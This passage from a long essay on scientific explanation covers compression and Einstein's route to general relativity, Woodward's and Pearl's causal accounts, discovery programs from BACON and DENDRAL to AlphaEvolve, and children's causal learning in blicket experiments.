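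Sutskever has since said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). This suggests that the models of 2025 did not yet predict well enough, but it doesn't refute his earlier argument, which was about models that do. Networks trained to predict orbits allow a more direct test.

### General relativity and the missing error

The main objection to the compression view is that a learner that improves by reducing its error needs an error to reduce. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Newton's theory had almost none when Einstein began to work on gravity in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's inertial mass, its resistance to being accelerated, equals its gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The only known anomaly, which astronomers had blamed on Vulcan,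 was the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, about one part in 12 million of the angle that Mercury travels.

Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905 covered only observers in uniform motion. While writing a review of it in 1907, he wanted to extend it to accelerating observers, and it struck him that a man falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist releases several objects from the same height, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, just as objects of every material fall together on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which is now called the equivalence principle. It gave a reason for the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which Newton's theory assumes. By 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows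 clocks.

Einstein then needed mathematics for curved space and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann. In their work of 1912 and 1913 they came very close to the right equations, but wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published ten complicated equations instead. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that this theory got Mercury's orbit wrong and could not handle rotation. He went back to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks that November. The third accounted for the orbit, and the last, on November 25, contained the final equations.

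The sailor's arithmetic shows how weak the incentive was. Suppose her 60-bit rule fails in only one second out of 1,000. Encoding that failure costs about 11 bits, so a rule that never fails is the better compression only if it is less than about 11 bits longer. A true rule of 100 bits loses to the false one of 60. (If failures continue at the same rate, the true rule pulls ahead after about 3,500 seconds.)

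An alternative to Einstein's theory was a patched version of Newton's, and the patch could be very short. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would turn by the extra amount observed if gravity fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The eight extra decimal digits take at most 27 bits to write down. The Moon's motion counted against Hall's exponent, but adding the extra turning to Mercury's tables would have taken even fewer bits. Nobody would have replaced the geometry of space to save so few bits.

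By Zahavy's own account, Mercury's orbit did help Einstein at the end, because it counted against his 1913 theory and for the final one. The error in the predicted orbit helped him choose between theories he already had, which is the role Popper gives to evidence, but it did not prompt him to look for them.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, add a case with even less error. In 1900 Max Planck had a formula that fitted the measured spectrum of the radiation from a hot body. He still wanted to know why it held, and he derived it by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* a new constant. The assumption did not make the formula fit any better, but in 1905 Einstein used it to explain a different phenomenon, how light knocks electrons out of metal. Balani and Panda attribute Planck's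 step to the infinite energy that classical physics predicted at high frequencies. The fitted formula is better evidence for their conclusion, because it already predicted the spectrum when the explanation was still missing.

### Whether Einstein was compressing theories

Zahavy considers the reply that Einstein may have been compressing the set of theories, not the data. Treating inertia and gravity as one thing removed an assumption, which shortens the description of the theory, *L*(*H*), even if the description of the data given the theory, *L*(*D* | *H*), stays the same length. Zahavy answers that such simplicity often shows only afterwards. Einstein abandoned some mathematics and wrote down wrong equations before he reached general relativity. Curved geometry makes the theory more complex before it makes it simpler, so a system driven by compression might have added a planet instead.

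This answer works against a learner that accepts only changes that immediately shorten its description, but it works less well against compression as a goal. Solomonoff's method weighs all programs at once, so it never has to pass through a worse one to reach a better one. Wrong turns are to be expected in any search, and many practical search methods accept temporary losses.

The missing error is a bigger problem for the reply. Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, and Einstein found that unacceptable. A description built only to predict can include both theories despite the conflict, using Newton's for planets and special relativity for fast particles, with a few extra bits to specify which applies where. Later evidence, such as the bending of starlight observed in 1919, did make general relativity the better compression. So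 description length can rank theories once the evidence is available, but it doesn't explain why Einstein wanted a new theory years earlier.

Balani and Panda also report Yong Zheng-Xin's reply that Einstein's route was not the only one. Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This weakens Zahavy's further claim, also disputed by Farmer, that the discovery depended on imagined bodily experience. Feynman's derivation gives little support to the compression view, since he started from premises rather than data, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907. Zahavy grants that a language model might derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts that current models could find those assumptions from what Einstein knew.

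### Why nobody can build the ideal predictor

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a program could eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate, a second program could run it and, at each step, output a digit that the first program gives no more than an even chance. The first program would never learn the resulting sequence, even though a computer generated it. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, but nobody can tell in general how close an approximation is. Any rule a computer can follow for when to stop approximating loses the guarantee of eventually learning every such pattern.

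If a computer could simulate a brain, as Deutsch believes, the proof applies to people as well as machines. It also means that the guarantee does not cover trained networks. Whether a network identifies what produced its data depends on which patterns it tends to learn, and Solomonoff's theory does not settle that.

Description length, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score, depends on the language used. If a computer has a built-in one-bit command that prints the sailor's record, the table has a shorter description than the rule. For any two general-purpose computers, the difference in description length has a fixed limit, so the difference per digit shrinks toward zero as the record grows. But Sterkenburg points out that for a particular record the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which computers are chosen. With neural networks, someone must also decide how precisely to write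 down the network's internal numbers, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice affects the trade-off between the two terms.

The history of relativity shows the same dependence. Einstein's final equation is

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ

with the curvature of space and time on the left and matter and energy on the right. It fits on one line only for readers who already know the geometry, which Einstein had to learn with Grossmann's help. In the language that most physicists used in 1907, the theory would have been very long. This makes Zahavy's remark about hindsight more exact, because the theory became short partly as physicists adopted the language that makes it short.

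Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The proof requires only that every candidate program starts with a weight above zero. A program with a starting weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ gives the same limit of 60 bits whether it got that weight for being short or for any other reason.

Even in an agreed language, the shortest description can leave out which thing depends on which. When the Sun is at 45 degrees, a list of flagpole heights with a rule for calculating the shadows is exactly as long as a list of shadow lengths with a rule for calculating the heights. Length therefore gives no reason to prefer the first description, which correctly treats the shadows as depending on the heights.

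## The view that explaining requires knowing causes

On the causal view, explaining something requires knowing what it depends on. For example, a flagpole's shadow depends on the pole, not the reverse. The philosopher James Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, and that people must in principle be able to use that dependence to change the outcome.

### What the outcome depends on

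For Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. Randomized trials achieve this by assigning a drug at random, so that a patient's health can't influence both the treatment and the recovery.

An explanation then needs a general relation E = *f*(C) and the actual value of C, which together give E. Hempel and Oppenheim asked for something similar. Woodward adds that the relation must give the values E would have taken if someone had set C differently, and so answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". By this test, John Jones's birth control pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

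The relation does not have to be a law of nature. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only until it overstretches. Within that range, the rule explains the pull. Hempel had difficulty because he could not define a law without what-if statements. Woodward avoids this difficulty by starting from those statements.

Explanations can also differ in depth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares Galileo's rule for the speed of a falling body with Newton's theory, which also gives the speed if the Earth had a different mass or the body fell from much higher up. Newton's explanation is deeper because it answers more questions about the same fall. Combining Galileo's rule with Boyle's law of gases would cover more systems but add nothing about falling. Similarly, Woodward thinks that a theory of a neural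 circuit in one species explains that circuit no better if other species are found to have it too. For Deutsch, the same discovery would show that the theory has reach.

Critics object that on this account the most detailed explanation is always the best, because it answers the most what-if questions. They also ask what makes an intervention possible. For example, nobody can double the Sun's mass, but Newton's theory gives the length of the year that would result.

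### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing, or *association*, concerns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases in which someone observes *x*. Doing, or *intervention*, concerns P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone sets *x* from outside.

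Salmon's barometer shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the air pressure is low on 30% of days, that storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and that the barometer reads correctly 95% of the time. The needle then points to low on 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32% of days. It points to low and a storm follows on 0.285 × 0.8 + 0.035 × 0.1 ≈ 23.2% of days. So

P(storm | needle low) = 0.2315 / 0.32 ≈ 0.72

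Now suppose that someone opens the case and fixes the needle at low. The needle no longer responds to the pressure, but the pressure and the storms carry on as before:

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Setting the needle to high also gives 0.31, so the needle does not affect the weather and does not explain it. A captain deciding whether to sail can still rely on the 0.72, as long as nobody has touched the needle.

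The two levels can even support opposite conclusions. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the others. Resistant patients usually show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe the drug. The doctors' choices lead to a survival rate of about 44%, which is higher than if everyone or no one received the drug.

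The *counterfactual* level concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl writes P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′) for the probability that *y* would have occurred under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ in fact occurred. Suppose that yesterday the pressure was low and a storm came, and we want to know whether it would have come at high pressure. Experiments that set the pressure would give the 80% chance of a storm at low pressure and the 10% chance at high pressure, but those results fit more than one answer. If every day that would be stormy at high pressure would also be stormy at low pressure, the chance that yesterday's storm would still have come is 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%. If no day would be stormy at both, it is zero. People who ask why a particular event happened often want an answer at this level.

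### What observations leave open

A complete record of needle, pressure and weather, however long, fits two accounts equally well. In the account above, the pressure drives both the needle and the storms. In the other, the needle controls the pressure, and the pressure brings the storms. Under this second account, the pressure is low on 89% of days when the needle is low, and fixing the needle at low raises the chance of a storm to 0.72. Someone could find out which account is true by fixing the needle for a single season, but not by watching for longer.

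The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues makes this general. For almost every system of causes, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. If the observed quantities are related in any way, a rival system in which a single hidden factor sets all of them can reproduce the record exactly, and in that system setting one quantity changes none of the others. More data cannot close this gap, unlike the one Shmueli described, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

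The theorem implies that people can learn about causes from observations only if they also make assumptions. Anyone who assumes that the pressure drives both the needle and the storms, and that nothing else connects the two, can calculate the 0.31 from the record without touching the barometer. Much of the research in the field is about which assumptions are enough. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of how a mother's stress affects her unborn child, where researchers have little choice but to rely on observations because nobody may induce stress in pregnant women. Bareinboim and colleagues add that fairly mild assumptions are often enough to work out parts of the causal structure.

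The theorem is also consistent with guessing at causes. Such a guess can go beyond the record, as conjectures do in Popper's account. Newton, for example, explained the orbits of the planets even though he could not intervene on them.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A system might need causal knowledge to do well, even if observation alone does not supply it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes.

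The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision affects how well it does but not the environment, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The agent must do well after any *local intervention*, which resets or shifts a variable without regard to the others. This includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot see, and random mixtures of interventions. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one in which a cause alters the spread of the results but never their average.

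The idea of the proof is to look for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Take a harbor master who decides each day whether ships stay in port. A day in port costs half as much as sailing into a storm, so she should keep the ships in when the chance of a storm exceeds 0.5. She can't see the barometer. Someone tells her that he will hold the pressure low with probability *q* and otherwise prevent any storm. If she decides well, she lets the ships sail when *q* is small and keeps them in once it passes 0.625. At that point the two choices are equally good, so the chance of a storm must be 0.5:

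0.625 × P(storm | do(pressure low)) = 0.5

The unknown probability is therefore 0.8, and nobody had to ask her about the weather to find it. Suppose he next mixes setting the needle with causing a storm directly. She changes her decision at the same value of *q* whether he sets the needle high or low, so the needle has no effect. With enough mixtures, an observer can reconstruct every cause that matters to her decision. If her decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

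"Learned" here means that someone who knew all the agent's decisions could work out the model, even if the agent couldn't state it. This is evidence that the agent holds causal knowledge, but not that it created any. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent could come to adapt so well. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data and assumptions together are not enough to determine it. Real agents also face far fewer kinds of change than the theorem requires, so we would expect them to have only partial causal knowledge.

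Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced adaptation to changes with the ability to reach goals that have many steps. Let *P* be the probability that an action leads from one state to another, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An observer can then recover *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

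√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. An agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action need not have such a model. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. These models describe what the agent's own actions lead to. An agent could have one without knowing how the parts of its environment affect each other, which Woodward would require of an explanation.

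### Whether language models are shut out

Pearl (2018) listed seven causal tasks that he considered impossible for systems that learn only associations. Language models learn which words tend to follow which, so this might seem to imply that they can't explain anything.

But associations among words differ from associations among the things the words describe. Medical journals publish the results of randomized drug trials, and physics textbooks describe how a pole's shadow would change if the pole were shorter. A model that learns to predict such sentences is learning from the results of interventions it never performed. The hierarchy theorem therefore does not stop it from answering causal questions about barometers. It can learn the answer as a student does, from an explanation that someone else created.

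Creating a new causal explanation is harder, because no text reports the decisive experiment. A language model, like a person, then needs good assumptions or experiments of its own. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model agents learn from experiments they run themselves. The agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, chose interventions in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, observed the results and tried to work out the law. Some worked in free-form text, while others used the researchers' method, EvoSCM, in which the agent maintains several rival causal models and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. The agent records each prediction in advance, revises any model whose prediction fails, and discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

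With GPT-5.5, the method raised the average score for explanations from 52% to 75% and the success rate on a single attempt from 7% to 56%. The agents also needed 1,685 experiments instead of 2,206. With the older GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2% to 38%. All the agents could intervene, so access to experiments was clearly not enough to explain well. A competing method, ModelSMC, made GPT-5.5 better at predicting but worse at explaining, reducing its prediction error from 0.028 to 0.018 and its explanation score from 52% to 43%.

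The researchers were testing their own method, apparently on only about eleven worlds, judging by the percentages. They also specified that the answer would be a network of causes, possibly with hidden factors, and which kinds of revision an agent could make. The language models still had to propose the causes themselves. This is enough to reject the claim that such systems cannot, in principle, give causal explanations, but their poor results without the method show how unreliable they can be when they organize the work themselves.

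### Explanations without causes

Some explanations seem to involve no causes. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk through the city of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through a part of the city, she uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave. A part with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where her walk starts or ends, and all four parts had an odd number. The proof explains why every attempt failed, whatever route the walker took and whatever the bridges were made of.

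Woodward's what-if test still works here. If the city had pulled down any one bridge, the walk would have been possible. People can intervene on the bridges, but the link between their arrangement and the walk is mathematical, so no experiment could refute it. In other cases, people can't intervene at all. For example, nobody can change the number of dimensions of space, but under natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three dimensions and not in four or more.

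The philosopher Michael Strevens replies that such explanations are causal. In his view, Euler's mathematics represents limits on where causes can take the walker. This is plausible for the bridges but less so for another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody can divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23, and it is hard to see what causal process this fact about numbers could represent.

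A better response keeps Woodward's demand that an explanation show what the outcome depends on, but requires interventions only where the dependence is causal. In pure mathematics, one can vary the conditions of a theorem instead. For example, the proof that there is always some pair of opposite points on the equator with the same temperature assumes that temperature varies continuously. Without that condition the conclusion can fail, so continuity is part of the reason it holds. A mathematician can discover this by reasoning, and so could a machine that had never run an experiment.

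## The view that discovery is a search a machine can carry out

The causal view describes what an explanation must contain, but not how anyone finds one. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found AI research, and his colleague Pat Langley thought that people find explanations with the same methods they use to solve puzzles. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981), Simon, Langley and Bradshaw argued that scientific discovery needs no theory of its own. Their evidence was a set of programs that rediscovered laws of physics and chemistry from data.

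### Searching instead of having insights

A search takes place in a *problem space*, which *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) defines by one or more starting states and the operators that turn one state into another. In chess, for example, the states are positions and the operators are legal moves. The searcher also needs a test for the goal and some way to choose between paths. Trying every path soon becomes impractical, so people and programs rely on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually lead in a promising direction.

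Simon and colleagues point out that experts rarely search much, because they have powerful methods made for their subject, while novices try things and back up when they fail. Revolutionary science resembles a novice's problem solving more than an expert's, because nobody has yet made methods for the new subject. They concede that the goal in science is often vaguer than in a puzzle. The astronomers who found Neptune knew they were looking for a planet, but Darwin could not have described in advance what he was looking for. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, note that words such as "intuition" and "incubation" indicate only that the discoverer was unaware of most of the steps, and do not explain how the discovery happened.

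DENDRAL, an early program of this kind, worked out the structure of molecules using data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into pieces and weighs the pieces. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed DENDRAL in 1965 to generate candidate structures, compare each one with the measured masses and eliminate those that didn't match.

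A molecule with three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen could be acetone, which has the oxygen on the middle carbon, or propanal, which has it on an end carbon, among other structures. Such molecules tend to break next to the carbon that holds the oxygen. Acetone then gives pieces of mass 43 and 15, and propanal gives two pieces of mass 29, so a strong signal at 43 is evidence against propanal. Larger molecules have many more possible structures. Twenty carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319, so DENDRAL also used chemists' rules to skip whole groups of them.

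### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

BACON, a program Langley began in the late 1970s, searches for laws in columns of numbers. If a column is constant, it reports a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. It then adds the result as a new column and applies the same rules to it.

In the table, *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* is its period in years.

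| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies these and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 3.540/3.538 for Mars and 140.85/140.71 for Jupiter. The program ignores discrepancies this small and reports that *D*³/*P*² is constant, which is Kepler's third law. Simon and colleagues ran the 1981 version, BACON.4, on all six planets that Kepler knew, and it took the same three steps.

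BACON.4 can also introduce quantities that nobody measured. In one run it received data on five blocks, joined in pairs by a spring and then released. For each pair, the ratio of the two accelerations was always the same, for example 1.2 for blocks A and B and 0.8 for A and C. The program gave each block a number, which physicists call its mass, and found that the ratio for any pair equals the ratio of the blocks' numbers, so B and C give 0.8/1.2, or 0.667. In this limited sense, BACON.4 did more than Norelli and colleagues' rule-guessing system, which never had to come up with a concept.

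Simon also tested whether people search in the same way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using heuristics much like BACON's.

### From formulas to programs

*Symbolic regression* replaces BACON's few rules with a kind of evolution. The computer starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data well without being too long, and alters and combines them to make the next generation. *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes how Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt developed at Cornell University in 2007, also designed further experiments to help choose between formulas. In 2009 Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that their method had recovered conservation laws from recordings of swinging pendulums. They had to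 guard against formulas that are constant whatever the data, such as sin²*θ* + cos²*θ*. Without a similar check, BACON would multiply *D*/*P* by *P* and treat *D* as a new quantity.

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot scientist that carried out its own experiments. They gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism in which some reactions had no known gene. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled genes with the right function in other organisms and conjectured that these were the genes for those reactions. It then grew yeast strains that lacked those genes, with and without added nutrients, and checked whether their growth changed as the conjecture implied. King's team confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. Removing a gene is an intervention, so Adam was testing causes as well as fitting data.

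In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the candidates are computer programs and language models write them. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that can run any candidate and score it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a program from a database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model and asks for changes that would raise the score.
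3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Until AlphaEvolve, 49 was still the record for complex numbers among methods that, like Strassen's, extend to larger matrices by treating blocks as single entries. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for such methods, and the evaluator scored each program by how few multiplications its best method needed.

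Later systems have changed parts of this loop. For example, TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training the language model on its own attempts at the problem, so the model that produces the guesses improves during the search.

### Who chose the columns

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, objected that BACON's programmers had already done the hard part, which was choosing the relevant data. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, but BACON was given two columns that people already knew to be the relevant ones. They write that the program works only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data" (quoted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*). *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts their similar complaint that the makers of STAHLp, a related program for chemistry, had represented the problem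 with the benefit of hindsight.

The law of refraction is an even clearer example than Kepler's. When light enters water, the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is constant. BACON.4 rediscovered this after receiving the sines. But nobody who measures a ray of light reads off a sine, and seeing that sines matter was most of the discovery. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, looked at what the program would have made of the historical data, which came mainly from Ptolemy's tables of the second century. For light passing from air into water, every entry fits

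*r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*²

where *i* is the angle in air and *r* the angle in water, both in degrees. Ptolemy had apparently smoothed his figures so that each step was half a degree smaller than the one before. A program looking for regularities in his table would have found this formula, which is wrong. At 80 degrees it gives 50, while the sine law gives about 48.

Heeffer also makes a weaker objection. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three invented planets at distances 1, 4 and 9, with periods 1, 8 and 27. He points out that *P* = 11*D*²/60 + 17*D*/12 − 6/10 fits these just as well, and concludes that the programmers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. This is fair criticism of that version, but real data rule out his formula, which gives a slightly negative period for Mercury, at a distance of 0.387.

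Neither Simon nor Langley seems to have replied directly to the 1992 paper, but their earlier work contains most of a reply. Bradshaw and colleagues treat the scientist's conception of the problem as given, and claim to cover only the path from data to laws. Langley and colleagues say they want methods sufficient for making discoveries, not an account of how scientists historically made them. This makes their claim defensible but much smaller, because the methods suffice only after someone has conceived the problem.

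Simon gave a better answer in *In Search of Insight* (1990), written with Craig Kaplan. They studied how people work out whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. People try one arrangement after another without success. Then some notice that each domino covers one black square and one white, while the missing corners were the same color, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon argued that these people had searched for a new way to represent the puzzle, using heuristics such as looking for what stays the same in every failed attempt.

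So changing a representation can be a search, at least when the useful feature is plainly visible. Chalmers and colleagues would not accept this as a general answer, because they argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle. A separate module that prepares representations for the search would therefore not answer their objection.

Qin and Simon's experiment supports both sides. Four of the 14 ordinary solvers found the law, which is good evidence that fitting the two columns does not require rare talent. But Kepler worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years before finding it in 1618. He was looking for harmonies he believed God had built into the planets' motions, and he tried proportions from music and geometry. If people can fit the columns in a laboratory session, most of those years must have gone into something BACON does not model.

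### What language models change

The user of BACON.6, a later version, still had to tell it which forms of law to try, such as *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*. Researchers have since tried to remove some of this help. Evans (2020), for instance, built a program that at first needed logical statements as input, then extended it to construct theories from raw video images.

A language model goes further because it can choose its own variables and write its program in any terms. The same network picks the terms and proposes the solution, without a separate module to prepare the representation. The 1992 objection that people have fixed the representation in advance is therefore much weaker against AlphaEvolve than against BACON.

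Even if people supplied the model's representations through its training text, people borrow representations from each other too. Einstein, for example, took the geometry of curved space from mathematicians, and his contribution was to see that a theory of gravity needed it. The fair comparison is whether a model can make that kind of choice when no text suggests it.

People also still supply the evaluator. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that a scientist's role can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. In program search, defining the objective includes deciding how to criticize every candidate. That is easy when the goal is fewer multiplications, but nobody knows how to do it for Deutsch's example, a theory of dark matter. Without an automatic evaluator, the model has to criticize the candidates itself, and the language-model agents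 that Ríos-García and colleagues tested often ignored evidence they had gathered. DENDRAL could not ignore its evidence, because eliminating candidates was part of its procedure.

### Whether the result explains anything

The results a search can return depend on what it searches through. DENDRAL searched through molecules, and the right molecule explains the spectrum. A chemist can use the molecule to work out which pieces would appear if the oxygen were on another carbon. Adam's conjectures about genes explain growth in the same way. Both programs could produce new explanations, but only of a kind that chemists and biologists had already specified.

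BACON's candidates are formulas. Simon and colleagues think describing and explaining differ in degree. They count a law as more explanatory if it introduces properties such as mass, and they note that a law derived from experiments can also be read causally. In Ohm's law, for example, changing the battery or the wire changes the current, but nobody can change the battery by changing the current. Woodward would agree that such a law explains the current, though not very deeply.

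Suppose someone gave BACON.4 the moons of Jupiter as well as the planets. The ratio in Kepler's law, *D*³/*P*², would be 1 for everything that circles the Sun and about 0.00095 for the moons, and the program could attach these numbers to the Sun and Jupiter as properties. They are the two bodies' masses in units of the Sun's mass. For a star with the number 2, the formula gives a planet at the Earth's distance a year of 258 days, which is also what Newton's theory gives for a star twice as massive as the Sun. But nothing in the program would connect the number with the amount of matter in a body, so nobody could use it to work out what would happen if two stars merged, or why there are tides.

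Anyone can check by algebra that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices works, which proves that 48 multiplications are enough. The check doesn't explain why 48 are enough or show whether 47 would be. Mathematicians know more about 2×2 matrices, because Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that no method can use fewer multiplications than the 7 in Strassen's.

A program can still help someone find the reason. In 2023 DeepMind used FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, to look for large sets of vectors that satisfy a certain condition. When the researchers read one of the winning programs, they noticed that the set it built stayed the same if they rotated the coordinates within any of four groups of three, a symmetry they had not put in. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and found better ones in higher dimensions, where the original search had been too slow.

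## How people create explanations

Qin and Simon's volunteers found Kepler's law in two columns of numbers, but people who need an explanation seldom start with the relevant data already picked out. Psychologists have studied explaining in many other groups, from toddlers with an unfamiliar toy to molecular biologists in their weekly meetings. They have learned a lot about how people test and use explanations, but much less about how they think of new ones.

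### Children and the blicket detector

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed children from two to four years old a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. They told the children that "blickets make the machine go" and asked which objects were blickets. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes two of the sequences they used. The table shows how many times the machine went on, out of the number of trials.

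| | One-cause sequence | Two-cause sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| B alone | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| A and B together | 2 of 2 | not shown |
| Children's answer | only A is a blicket | both are blickets |

In both sequences, the machine went on in all three trials with A and in two of the three with B. A child who only counted how often the machine went on with each object would have given the same answer both times. The children gave different answers, so they must have taken into account that in the first sequence the machine went on with B only when A was also present.

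According to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, most children can make this inference at 19 months. In a harder version, children see two objects work when used together, and then see one of them fail alone. They should infer that the other is the blicket. Most two-year-olds do, but most 19-month-olds do not.

Children also infer causes they cannot see. *Inferring Unseen Causes* reviews experiments in which preschoolers learned how a set of puppets moved and then saw the puppets break the pattern. The children tended to say that "something else" was responsible. Other children had to find a hard object by shaking closed boxes, and they chose to shake it with a soft object rather than another hard one. This was the informative choice because a second hard object would have rattled anyway. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional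 interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) reports that children of this age can also learn from interventions how causes are arranged, as we would expect on the causal view.

Gopnik, in *Scientific Thinking in Young Children*, calls such learning "strikingly similar" to much of what scientists do. The similarity is clearest in how children use evidence. But in the blicket experiments, the adult supplied the form of the explanation (some objects make the machine go), and the child only had to pick from the objects on the table. That is closer to choosing among possible answers than to creating an explanation. In *Inferring Unseen Causes*, the experimenters asked whether the cause was one thing, another "or something else", so the children did not have to come up with the idea of a hidden cause themselves.

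### What explaining does to the person who explains

Students learn from explaining things, even to themselves. Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested why in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization*. Adults studied examples of invented categories, and some had to explain why each item belonged where it did. In three experiments, those who explained were more likely to find a broad rule behind the categories than those who described the items, thought aloud or studied however they liked.

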